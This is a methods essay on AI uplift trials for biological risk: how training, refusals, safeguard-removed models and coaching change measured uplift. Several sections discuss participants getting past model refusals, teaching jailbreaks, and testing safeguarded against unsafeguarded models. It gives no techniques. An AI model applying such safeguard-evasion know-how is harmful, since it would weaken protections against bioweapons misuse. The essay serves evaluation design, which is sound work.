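A run-in before random assignment also lets unreliable participants leave before they can unbalance the groups. Two of the 77 people in Hong and colleagues' AI group withdrew within 48 hours without ever opening the models, and both had to count as failures. A run-in of a few days might have caught them. Like a competence check, though, a run-in narrows the study population, in this case to people persistent enough to finish it.

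Researchers can also assign people to groups first and then ignore the results from the early hours. This works for a trial with many short, separate tasks, as long as the researchers ignore the same hours in both groups, since the control group is also getting used to the work. It doesn't work when the outcome is a single achievement such as producing virus particles, because the work people do in the first week contributes to their success in the eighth.

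A run-in also can't prepare people for a future model. If a much better one arrives after 20 hours of practice, some habits will carry over, but others, such as breaking every request into tiny steps, may become a waste of time. Participants would then lose some of the benefit of their practice. Researchers who want to measure practised users could keep the models fixed until the trial ends, but the result would then apply to models that many people had already stopped using.

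## Should the control group be trained too, and when?

A run-in before random assignment prepares the control group as well as the AI group. Researchers could also give everyone a tutorial before assignment, but the control group will never use the model in the trial, so it would be cheaper to teach only the AI group. They could instead teach the control group something else, such as how to search the web well, though each of these designs measures something different.

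Suppose, in a hypothetical trial, that 20% of novices finish a laboratory task with only the internet, and 30% finish it with the internet and AI. After a course in using AI, 42% of the group with AI finish. The course also raises the share of the internet-only group who finish to 22%, because practice in asking precise questions improves their web searches. A course in web searching would instead raise it to 25%.

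| Who gets a course | AI group | Control group | Uplift | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 20% | 10 points | Access, for people with no course |
| Only the AI group | 42% | 20% | 22 points | Access and the course combined |
| Everyone, before assignment | 42% | 22% | 20 points | Access, for people who took the course |
| Each group, in its own tools | 42% | 25% | 17 points | AI with an AI course, compared with search with a search course |

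Training only the AI group gives the largest figure because it credits the model with the 2 points that the course gives people who never use AI:

$$\underbrace{42-20}_{\text{only AI group trained}} = \underbrace{(42-22)}_{\text{everyone trained}} + \underbrace{(22-20)}_{\text{course without AI}}$$

Sometimes a trial should measure the combined effect of access and training, because people who get access to a model in real life may also watch tutorials about it, and people without access have no reason to. The researchers should then describe the result as the effect of access plus a particular course, because a different course would give a different number.

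Hong and colleagues trained all participants before assignment, so their trial did not measure the combined effect of LLM access and training, even though they call the treatment "access to LLMs with LLM training" in their methods section.

If participants are trained before assignment, nobody knows which group they will be in, so everyone has the same reason to pay attention. The main drawback is teaching people who won't use what they learn. In Hong and colleagues' trial, training the control group took about 300 hours of participants' time, compared with nearly 12,000 scheduled hours in the laboratory. In a trial that lasts an afternoon, a four-hour course would roughly double the time each control participant had to give.

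In parallel training, each group learns to use its own tools, so the trial compares the AI group with well-prepared people who don't have AI. That suits a trial about motivated actors, who would presumably learn to search well if they had no model. But the result depends on how good both courses are, and a poor search course makes the model look better. The AI group can usually search the web too, so it should also get the search course. Otherwise it would be less prepared than the control group to search.

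### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues used parallel training in an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues had run theirs. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026) as *Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers*.

In spring 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to two equal groups. The AI group got GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it for technical problems. The control group got training of the same length in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow and Khan Academy. Both courses combined videos with interactive practice.

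Each person then had up to 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, drawn at random from three: cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics, and predicting football results. The researchers designed the tasks with staff from OpenAI so that GPT-4 could help with them but would get them wrong on its own. They also gave the tasks to 44 of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI, and used their average score as a benchmark.

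The table shows how far each group fell below the data scientists, in percentage points.

| Task | Control group | AI group | Gain with AI | Gain after allowing for unequal submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 47 to 56 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 19 to 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | 16 to 20 |

These large gains probably did not come from one group getting more instruction, because both groups' courses were the same length. But the experiment can't show how much either course contributed, because every participant took one. If the 20-minute Stack Overflow course taught non-programmers almost nothing, the experiment came close to comparing a trained AI group with an untrained control group.

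The last column of the table accounts for the difference in submission rates. About 78% of the control group submitted something for the coding task, compared with about 85% of the AI group. Some people in the AI group presumably submitted only because they had help, and the control group's average leaves out people like them. Wiles and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that assumes access to AI never makes anyone less likely to submit. The extra 7 percentage points are about 8% of the AI group's submissions. Nobody knows which 8%, so the method removes the best 8% to get the lowest plausible gain, then the worst 8% instead to get the highest. On all three tasks, even the lowest figure is close to the original estimate.

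Dropout over the whole experiment was more serious. In the AI group, 260 of 493 people (53%) finished both tasks, compared with 227 of 493 (46%) in the control group. Wiles and colleagues report that the difference is not significant (p = 0.13). That p-value matches a test comparing the counts 260 and 227, which ignores how many people started. A standard comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04, so people in the control group were probably more likely to leave.

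### Leaked knowledge, attention and confidence

A course can improve people's results without the model's help, most simply by teaching them the subject. Suppose a lesson on sending photographs uses a picture of someone holding a pipette at the wrong angle. Everyone who takes the lesson learns something about pipettes. If only the AI group takes it, that group may pass a pipetting test more often without asking the model anything. Even if the model were useless, one careless lesson could produce a 4-point gap between the groups, as large as the gap on the pipetting task in Hong and colleagues' trial, where both groups took the same course.

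McCaslin and colleagues raise the concern that if only the AI group is trained, subject knowledge leaked by the course can look like uplift, and suggest that training both groups may avoid this. It does, but if the course teaches novices how to hold a pipette, and the model would have told them anyway, the control group gets the same advice and the measured uplift will be too small. The only way to avoid both errors is to keep the subject out of the course.

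To check whether AI training also taught participants the subject being tested, researchers can give them a short quiz straight after it. Wiles and colleagues asked five technical questions at the end of their experiment and told everyone to answer without ChatGPT. Overall, the AI group did no better than the control group, so prompting lessons and up to three hours of work with GPT-4 had taught it little extra data science. But both groups may have learned something, because the control group had also taken a course and attempted the tasks.

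The attention participants get during training can also bias the results. Four hours with a friendly instructor may make them feel that the researchers expect a lot of them. If their cells die, they may try again when someone in an untrained control group would give up. More attempts lead to more successes, which the researchers would attribute to the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that access to a model can itself make people more motivated and engaged. Whether to remove that effect depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Real users might also persist for longer because a chatbot keeps suggesting things to try, so a trial of the model's practical effect should arguably count it. But real users don't have the trial's instructor. Giving the control group a session of equal length with the same instructor removes the instructor's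 influence from the comparison and leaves the model's. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features turned off, so that the effect of the interface isn't mistaken for the effect of the model.

Extra confidence in AI doesn't always help. After the experiment, Wiles and colleagues' AI group rated GPT-4's chance of solving problems it could not solve 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. The researchers can't tell whether the course or the use of GPT-4 caused this. On the statistics task, GPT-4 raised scores by about 16 points for people who had overrated it before the experiment and by 25 points for the others, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

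### Who leaves, and who uses AI secretly

If people learn their group before the training, some of the control group may be disappointed and leave. The effect on the result depends on who leaves. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and the model is useless, so the same number in each group, 20, would finish the task. If the 20 keenest people leave the control group, and eight of them would have finished, then 12 of the remaining 80 finish, or 15%. The useless model then appears to raise success from 15% to 20%.

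Researchers often count people who leave as failures, but here that increases the error, because the control group's rate falls to 12%. It would work if the least able people had left. Then all 20 successes would come from the 80 who stayed, and counting the others as failures would correctly give 20% in both groups. Researchers rarely know whether the people who left were more or less able, so preventing unequal dropout is better than correcting for it.

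Hong and colleagues seem to have kept dropout similar in both groups. Thirteen of the 77 people in the AI group and 12 of the 76 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers admitted only people willing to be in either group, paid them by the hour and added a bonus for finishing. Everyone also spent four hours on the course before being assigned to a group, which may have put off the least committed. We can't tell from the trial which of these measures worked.

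Training everyone has a drawback, however, because it shows the control group how useful AI could be and then takes it away. Some people may use it anyway. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly uses the model and does as well as the AI group, then

$$\text{measured uplift} = (1-c)\times\text{true uplift}.$$

In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had gained as much as the AI group, the true gap in growing cells would be just over 14 points, compared with the measured 13.5. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but the trial made cheating difficult. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the researchers blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results.

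Wiles and colleagues relied more on trust. They simply instructed control participants not to use ChatGPT, according to *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*. About 44% of those who finished used it every day at work. If a fifth of the control group had broken the rule and gained as much as the AI group, the true gain on the coding task would have been about 61 points instead of 49. Few probably broke the rule, judging by the control group's low coding scores. Researchers would have much less reason to be confident of this in an online trial with anonymous participants.

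Other people in the control group may obey the rule but lose motivation. A participant who learned in the course that a model could read a photograph of their cells may put less effort into searching for similar pictures. Some may instead work harder to prove that they don't need AI. Reduced effort in the control group makes uplift look larger, and extra effort makes it look smaller.

Hong and colleagues' control group reported about as much effort and frustration as their AI group, which is some evidence that the control group kept trying, though people may not admit to giving up. To keep their control group motivated, Wiles and colleagues promised recognition to the top performers among people with similar resources, so nobody had to compete against colleagues with ChatGPT. They also asked everyone not to discuss the experiment. An uplift trial could also promise control participants access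 to the models afterward, although some might then save their effort for later.

### Randomising both the course and the model

None of the designs so far shows how much the course changes uplift. For that, researchers need a two-by-two design, which randomly assigns both the course and access to the model. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, it would produce these results:

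| | No AI | AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Course | 22% | 42% | 20 points |
| Effect of the course | 2 points | 12 points | |

The main effect of AI is its average effect across people who did and didn't take the course, which is (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points. The main effect of the course is (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 points. The interaction is the amount by which the course increases uplift, which is 20 − 10 = 10 points.

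The researchers could assign the course first and model access afterwards, so that nobody knows during the course whether they will get to use the model. Participants who don't take the course could spend the same time with the same instructor on something irrelevant to the task, such as a spreadsheet lesson.

A trial large enough to detect the main effect of AI is usually far too small to detect the interaction. To see why, suppose each of the four cells has $n$ people, and individual results vary with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of each cell then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. When we add or subtract independent averages, their variances add up, and when we halve a quantity, its variance falls to a quarter. The main effect of AI is half of a sum and difference of all four averages, whereas the interaction is the same kind of sum and difference without the halving:

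$$\text{variance of main effect} = \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{4\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{variance of interaction} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is the square root of the variance, so it is twice as large for the interaction. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs about four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes another factor of four, or 16 times the original sample. For a main effect $M$ and an interaction $I$, the general rule is

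$$\frac{\text{people needed for the interaction}}{\text{people needed for the main effect}} = \left(\frac{2M}{I}\right)^2.$$

In the invented example this is $(2 \times 15/10)^2 = 9$. The rule is only approximate for a task that people either finish or don't, because the variance then depends on the success rate.

Hong and colleagues' plan shows what this means in practice. By their calculation, about 150 people would give a 90% chance of detecting the 21.6-point gap that they expected. If a two-by-two trial had the same average gap, the same 150 people would be enough to detect it. The numbers for the interaction are much larger:

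| Interaction | Uplift without the course | Uplift with the course | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6 points | 10.8 points | 32.4 points | About 600 |
| 10.8 points | 16.2 points | 27.0 points | About 2,400 |

If a course raised uplift from 16 points to 27, a two-by-two trial of 150 people would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference, even though it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Readers should therefore conclude almost nothing from a finding that the course made "no significant difference to uplift". The main effect of AI access would also be hard to use, because it describes a population in which exactly half of the people have taken the course.

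### When a smaller design is enough

Researchers who only want to know whether a course helps people use the model don't need a group without AI. They can give everyone access and randomly assign the course, as Ma and colleagues did with their two kinds of training. In the invented example, they would compare 42% with 30%. At the error rates Hong and colleagues chose, they would need about 540 people to detect this 12-point gap, compared with about 2,700 to detect the 10-point interaction in the two-by-two trial.

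The two gaps differ because the smaller trial's gap includes the 2 points that the course gives people even without AI. That makes little difference if the course uses examples from other subjects. If it teaches the subject of the task, the 2 points could become 10, and biology learned in the course would look like better use of the model. The smaller trial also can't measure uplift, since everyone in it uses AI. It is best for choosing between courses in a pilot, or for finding out after a disappointing trial whether better-trained participants would have got more from the model.

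If researchers need an estimate of uplift as well, they can add one group with neither AI nor the course, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did. In the example, uplift would be 10 points without the course and 22 with it. The difference is again 12 points, because the control group's 20% cancels out:

$$(42-20)-(30-20) = 42-30 = 12$$

The three-group trial saves the cost of training people who won't use the model, but it can't separate the course's effect on participants' use of AI from the effect of anything else the course teaches them. The researchers also have to stop people who took the course from passing tips to those who didn't. They could put the groups in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did with their two groups.

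## Should participants get help with refusals?

A course can teach people to ask clear questions, but the model may still decline to answer them. A novice who takes the first refusal as final goes back to the search engine, and their low score is then a poor measure of the model's ability.

Giving up on the model lowers measured uplift just as never opening it does. If access to a model with no safeguards would raise the success rate by $U$ percentage points, and a share $q$ of the AI group gives up after a refusal and does only as well as the control group, then

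$$\text{measured uplift} = (1-q)\times U.$$

A measured uplift of 10 points could come from a model that adds 10 points for everyone, one that adds 20 points but that half the group gives up on, or one that adds 40 points but that three quarters give up on. The last model is far more dangerous, but the trial's main result would be the same for all three.

Participants who don't give up after a refusal still lose time. This happened to the students in OpenAI's trial, though they probably didn't run out of time. Their median finishing time was a little over three hours of the five allowed, and only two of the trial's 100 participants failed to finish.

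### Four ways to handle refusals

| What the AI group gets | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| A model with its safeguards removed | What the model can do for people like these |
| The released model, with no advice | What the product allows people who may stop at a refusal |
| The released model, and permission to keep trying | What the product allows people who know they may persist |
| The released model, and specialist help | What the product allows people with an expert beside them |

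Removing the safeguards gives the cleanest measure of the model's ability, which matters even for a product that will have safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer who tests only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone later got around its safeguards. But outside researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to get an unsafeguarded version, and that version may differ in more than its refusals. OpenAI noticed that its research-only GPT-4 wrote longer lists than the standard model (18 items against 10 in one example), included more statistics and was more willing to cite web addresses. Any extra uplift from such a model may be partly due to its style.

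Giving participants the released model with no advice on refusals would make its safeguards look more effective than they are, even though it seems like the most natural way to test a product. Participants have signed consent forms and agreed to follow rules, so some will treat a refusal as a rule of the study and stop, whereas a person who wants to cause harm would not feel bound by it.

One sentence in the instructions can address refusals by telling participants that a refusal comes from the model, not the researchers, and that they may rephrase their request or use any other source the trial allows. This sentence teaches no skill, and any trial of a released product should include it by default.

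Specialist help with refusals is a form of coaching, so if the AI group does well, the result partly reflects the specialist's skill, and we can't tell how many attackers would have similar help. If the group does badly even with a specialist advising on every refusal, that is strong evidence that the safeguards work.

Staff can also help by accident. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, each facilitator checked in on roughly 5 to 15 participants and resolved technical difficulties. A novice may well mistake a refusal for a technical difficulty. Unless the researchers decide beforehand what facilitators should say, some participants will get advice and others won't, depending on their facilitator.

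### Why mixing them makes a result unreadable

OpenAI's trial changed two things at once, because the experts and the students used different versions of GPT-4. Of the four possible combinations, it tested two:

| Gain in accuracy, out of 10 | Standard GPT-4 | Research-only GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Experts | Not tested | 0.88 |

The experts gained 0.63 points more than the students. Experts may ask better questions, refusals may have held the students back, or the research-only model may have given fuller answers. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference may be due to chance, but even a much larger trial with this design couldn't separate these explanations. OpenAI gave only the experts the research-only model because it considered the model too sensitive for anyone but vetted experts working under supervision.

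Refusal counts can't settle whether participants should get help, because they depend on the counting method. In OpenAI's study, a search for typical refusal wording made refusals look ten times as common among students as among experts. When OpenAI instead asked GPT-4 to look for refusals and errors, GPT-4 found 28 affected responses from students and 17 from experts, less than twice as many.

Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers but describe no change to the models' trained refusals, so strictly speaking their trial measured neither the models' full ability nor that of the released products. This may have mattered little, because the human cells were free of known pathogens and the virus and bacteria don't cause disease. A model has less reason to refuse help with this harmless work than with the dangerous work it stands in for.

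Harmless stand-ins of this kind are common because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes, live trials of malicious tasks face serious ethical constraints. But a stand-in that triggers no refusals can't test the safeguards. Even if Hong and colleagues had left all the safeguards on and found the same result, we wouldn't know how often the models would refuse to help someone working with a dangerous virus.

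A trial can include both versions of a model if it gives them to separate groups. Gupta and colleagues list, among earlier studies, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts in three groups. It used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the third group had only the internet, as seems likely, the design could answer both questions. The trial found no significant uplift, but groups of about ten people would reveal only very large effects.

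Researchers can also answer the questions one after the other. After Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons, Amazon added training data aimed at that problem and updated its content filters. In a second round of tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper doesn't report whether the first version refused requests, so the first round may not have measured the model's full ability.

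Testing the unsafeguarded model first is usually better. If well-prepared participants gain nothing from a model that never refuses, refusals are very unlikely to be the reason the product's uplift is low, and a second trial is unnecessary. If they gain a lot, the developer knows how much depends on the safeguards and can test those next.

### What does the 89.6% figure show?

The best-known figure on refusals in an uplift trial comes from Zhang's team, who left the models' safeguards on. Their paper's abstract says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. The main text says only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which is the accurate version.

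After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. A language model read these notes and tagged anyone who described struggling with refusals or safety filters. It tagged 10.4% of the AI group and left the other 89.6% untagged. No question was specifically about refusals. The closest was a request to describe moments when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating.

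That prompt gave people a fair chance to complain, and one complaint in any of their notes was enough to count, so the figure is some evidence that refusals weren't a constant obstacle. But the 89.6% would include anyone who got an answer after three refusals and then wrote only about virology, and anyone who gave up on the model after one refusal and didn't think it worth mentioning.

There are other reasons to be careful with the figure:

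- Some participants were expert red teamers. A refusal that would stop a beginner may not have struck them as a difficulty.
- Only 100 of the 206 written questions came from the two sets about viruses and human pathogens. Models have little reason to refuse a question about routine laboratory technique, so many participants may have met few refusals to complain about.
- Participants could use models from several companies. The figure describes that whole collection, and no single product's safeguards.
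- The number of people behind the figure is unclear. The percentages in the table it comes from fit an AI group of 77, and 10.4% would then be eight people. The study had only 57 participants, and no group of 57 or fewer could produce all of those percentages.

The same table has a separate "LLM refusal" tag, but it can't fill the gap. The paper doesn't define the tag, and it applies to 25% of the AI group and 22% of the control group, even though the control group had no models to refuse them.

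The models refused far more often when Zhang's team tested them alone on the long virology design problem. The team ran four models ten times on each part, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Each refusal scored zero, which lowered the models' average. For example, if two models scored 0.8 and the other two refused everything, the average would be 0.4, even though no model scored near that. Unusually for the study, the novices with AI beat the models' average on this problem, partly because of the refusals.

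The two findings are compatible because the researchers sent each model a fixed prompt that set out the task, whereas participants wrote their own requests, chose their own models and had a scientific paper that covered much of what they needed. The participants' silence still doesn't show that the safeguards had no effect. Refusals, as well as the scientific paper, could help explain why the AI group did no better than the control group on this problem.

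Zhang's team therefore go further than this evidence supports when they conclude that current safeguards barely mitigate dangerous use. They could test that conclusion with their existing logs, which cover every query except those to Google's Deep Research tool, by checking how often each model refused, what the participant did next, and whether the participant eventually got an answer. Future trials should make the same checks, ask participants directly whether a model refused them, and keep everyone who met refusals in the analysis.

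### Teaching a skill that participants keep

Any trial on a dangerous subject risks teaching participants something dangerous. OpenAI gave each of its five tasks a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. It admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It also kept the trial to 100 people, partly because every repeat, by OpenAI or another developer, exposes a new group to hazardous information.

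These precautions work less well for lessons in getting past refusals, because a way around a model's safeguards may work on topics the trial didn't cover, whereas a fact about one agent is useful only to somebody interested in that agent. Participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement can still use what they learned.

Training everyone before random assignment helps keep the groups comparable, but it makes the problem worse by teaching jailbreaks to people who don't need them. Of the 100 people who took OpenAI's course, only the 25 or so students with the standard GPT-4 had any use for the part on jailbreaks. The others either had no model or had one that didn't refuse. A trial that must teach this material should teach it separately from the shared course, and only to people who will face refusals.

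Measuring the effect of such lessons would mean teaching many more people to defeat safeguards. A two-by-two trial could need about 2,400 participants, half of whom would take the course. An ethics board seems very unlikely to approve teaching 1,200 strangers these skills to estimate how much the lessons help.

The argument for teaching participants to get past refusals is that it adds little risk. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and advice on getting past refusals isn't secret either. Teaching some of it to a few dozen vetted students probably doesn't change the world's risk much. That's a reasonable argument for a small trial, but using a model with its safeguards removed is usually a safer way to get the same measurement. Participants don't need those lessons, and they lose access to the model when the trial ends. OpenAI's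 experts could use such a model only during the experiment, in a monitored room, without their phones.

A model that never refuses gives dangerous answers to anyone who asks. That may be acceptable with vetted experts, who already know much of the material. For novices, a harmless stand-in task is safer, like the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If a developer also needs to know how well its safeguards resist an expert, a few vetted specialists can attack them directly, without teaching anyone else.

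Ordinary ethics review may not catch all of this, because an ethics board mainly protects the people in a study, and a lesson on refusals mostly endangers people outside it. Hong and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and also consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the advisory board, so it wasn't wholly independent. A similar group, without the funders, could read any guidance on refusals before participants see it.

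Publishing that guidance in full would spread the skill further, but leaving it out would make the result impossible to interpret. For sensitive details in general, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body. In an uplift trial, the public report needs to leave out only the wording of the advice, and could still state which safeguards were on, what kind of help participants got and from whom, and how many refusals they met.

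## How far can too little or too much coaching distort the estimate?

The way a trial prepares its participants can change its conclusion about the same model. Suppose 10% of novices finish a laboratory task with only the internet. Researchers test one model on similar novices four times, preparing the AI group differently each time. The model's developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if the model at least doubles novices' success rate.

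| Preparation | AI group | Control group | Difference | Risk ratio | At least double? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14% | 10% | 4 points | 1.4 | No |
| Half-day course | 18% | 10% | 8 points | 1.8 | No |
| 40 hours of practice | 24% | 10% | 14 points | 2.4 | Yes |
| Live coaching | 35% | 10% | 25 points | 3.5 | Yes |

The company would release the model as it is if trial participants got no training or a half-day course, but it would add safeguards if they got live coaching or 40 hours of practice.

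The verdict also depends on how the company defines its threshold. METR (2026), which took part in the trial by Hong and colleagues, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. If the threshold were 15 points, only live coaching would cross it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample report to illustrate their standard, and it lists an uplift of 30 points as one of the warning signs. None of the four trials reaches that level.

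Danger to the public doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to novices' success in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift, if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is an informed guess, but it makes sense because an attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues did for their participants.

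*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against reducing uplift to a single yes-or-no test and recommends measuring success at several points along the procedure. That would show where the AI group does better, whereas a threshold set between 18% and 24% would give opposite answers for those two results. But a company still has to decide whether to release the model, so someone has to set a threshold.

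### The case that light training understates the risk

A motivated actor has far more time than any trial gives. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, while participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory had at most 156. The researchers accept that their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. McCaslin and colleagues add that people very often find new ways to improve a model's performance after its release. They ask developers to predict how much better it might do within three to six months.

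The best evidence that novices leave a lot of a model's ability unused comes from Zhang's team, who gave the same biology questions to novices with AI and to the models alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | Best model alone | Average model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | – |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | – | 0.411 |
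| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 | 0.107 |

The novices scored about half as high as the best model on the molecular biology test and about 70% as high on LAB-Bench. Experts with only the internet scored 0.325 on the first test. The novices scored lower than that, even though they had access to a model that outscored the experts.

The researchers gave the models a plain prompt with no worked examples, so better prompting might have widened the gap between the models and the novices. But comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, because they couldn't know in advance which model would do best.

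The two exceptions are less impressive than they look. On the pathogen test, the novices only tied with the average model, and the best model presumably did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, they beat the best model, which Zhang's team take as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the test had only 18 questions, so the novices' score of 0.278 is five right answers, compared with about four for the best model. A few participants also found the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

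The gap may have grown since then. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), the latest models score 55% to 61% on a virology troubleshooting test when working alone. The novices in Zhang's trial scored 28%, but they used models from 2025, and nobody has measured what novices would score with the newer ones.

A sentence of advice might be enough to close this gap on written tests. Zhang's team found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most of the AI group (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and some may have rejected correct ones. A novice who simply submitted the best model's answers to the molecular biology test would have scored nearly twice the group's average. In a laboratory, advice to defer to the models could backfire, because they often gave Hong and colleagues' participants wrong DNA sequences.

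### Why a standalone score is not a ceiling

On a multiple-choice test, anyone who copies the model's answers gets the model's score. That score is therefore roughly the most an assisted novice could achieve, and any shortfall roughly measures the novice's missing skill at using the model. Even on this kind of test, a person might do better by comparing several models or searching the web.

The idea breaks down for physical work. A chatbot can't hold a pipette, so if the task is to grow cells, its standalone score is zero and every novice who succeeds has beaten it. Its score on written questions about growing cells doesn't set a limit either. Suppose novices need both correct instructions and good technique, and their technique is good enough 30% of the time. If they manage to get correct instructions from a model half of the time, then

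$$0.5 \times 0.3 = 15\%$$

of them succeed. If the model is right 80% of the time and they use it perfectly, 24% succeed. Even a flawless model would get them only to 30%, unless it also improved their technique, for example by spotting a handling mistake in a photograph. In that case their success rate could go higher than 30%. A high score on written questions is therefore compatible with almost any result in the laboratory.

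Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in these tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. They suggest that benchmarks may therefore overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices.

### Would months of practice really help?

One reason to doubt that a lightly trained group understates the risk by much is that heavier AI users in Hong and colleagues' trial were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence, but if practice had a very large effect, we might expect to see some sign of it.

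Better models may also require less skill from users. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to make up plausible but wrong sequences than the ones his team tested. A novice's difficulty in catching such mistakes would then matter less, so a lightly trained group would give a more accurate estimate, though probably also a higher one.

Practice may not fix the most serious problem either. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told the newspaper that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Months of using a chatbot would teach them to ask for evidence and compare answers, but they might still not know enough biology to judge what they find.

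Finally, a motivated actor without AI could spend those months learning too. Suppose, in the invented example, six months of work with AI raised novices' success rate to 40%. Compared with the original control group's 10%, that is a fourfold uplift. But if people who spent the same six months learning from the internet reached 25%, the uplift would be only 1.6-fold. More time could raise or lower the ratio, depending on which group learns faster. A fair estimate for motivated actors needs a control group that has had the same time to prepare.

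### The case that heavy coaching overstates the risk

A coach can supply expertise that an attacker would lack. For example, a virologist might sit beside a novice who is using AI to plan a DNA assembly, pick the model that is best at reading sequences, write the request, and notice that one of the suggested fragments is wrong. The novice would then order the right materials instead of losing several days to the wrong ones. The trial would record a success for the AI group, and the company would treat it as evidence about the model.

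Coaches are most useful where models are weakest, as with the DNA sequences in Hong and colleagues' trial. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models often encouraged experts who proposed an unworkable idea, and elaborated on it. A good coach would stop a novice from following either kind of bad advice, so the measured uplift would not reflect the weaknesses that protect the public.

Researchers can estimate the coach's contribution by coaching a control group as well. In the invented example, suppose that 20% of novices finish the task with a coach and the internet but no AI. The 35% success rate with AI and a coach is then an uplift of

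$$\frac{35\%}{20\%} = 1.75,$$

which is below the company's threshold, instead of 3.5. The difference is still 15 percentage points, slightly more than the 14 points after 40 hours of practice. The ratio and the difference now point in opposite directions, and neither is wrong. The ratio is smaller because coached novices already do fairly well without AI.

### Teaching a skill or doing part of the task

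Coaching inflates the estimate in this way when it does some of the participants' work for them, but not when it gives them an ability they could use by themselves.

| What the participant needs | Teaching a skill | Doing part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable model | Showing how to put one question to two models and compare the answers | Picking the model that is best at this task |
| A good request | Explaining that the model needs to know the equipment and what has gone wrong so far | Writing the prompt |
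| A correct answer | Practising how to look for evidence that the model didn't choose | Pointing out which fragment is wrong |

Researchers can test which kind of help they gave by taking the coach away. If participants still do better on a new problem a week later, they have learned a skill, but if they fall back to where they started, the coach was doing part of the task. A short exercise at the end of the trial would be enough, as long as researchers compare the results with those of people who never had a coach.

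Special software is harder to classify. McCaslin and colleagues mention a tool that would send live video from a laboratory bench to a model so the model could help with troubleshooting. An attacker probably won't have a tool that the researchers built, but software is easier to copy than an expert. Once a similar tool is on sale, any attacker may be able to use it. It makes sense to include such a tool if the developer expects one to become available during the model's lifetime, as long as the researchers report that the result describes the model and the tool together. Hong and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover models with extra tools, such as software that automates laboratory work.

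In every laboratory trial, researchers do part of the task for the participants, even if they give them little training. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, 17 ready-made DNA fragments and the sequences that participants had to build. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to make a product from start to finish. Both groups got the same help, so it didn't favour the AI group. But success rates were probably higher than they would be elsewhere, and participants couldn't use the models to help them get materials or set up a laboratory.

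### Attackers can get help too

Attackers can learn from other people, use prompts that others have shared, or recruit a specialist. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. For a group like that, live coaching is a fairly realistic trial condition.

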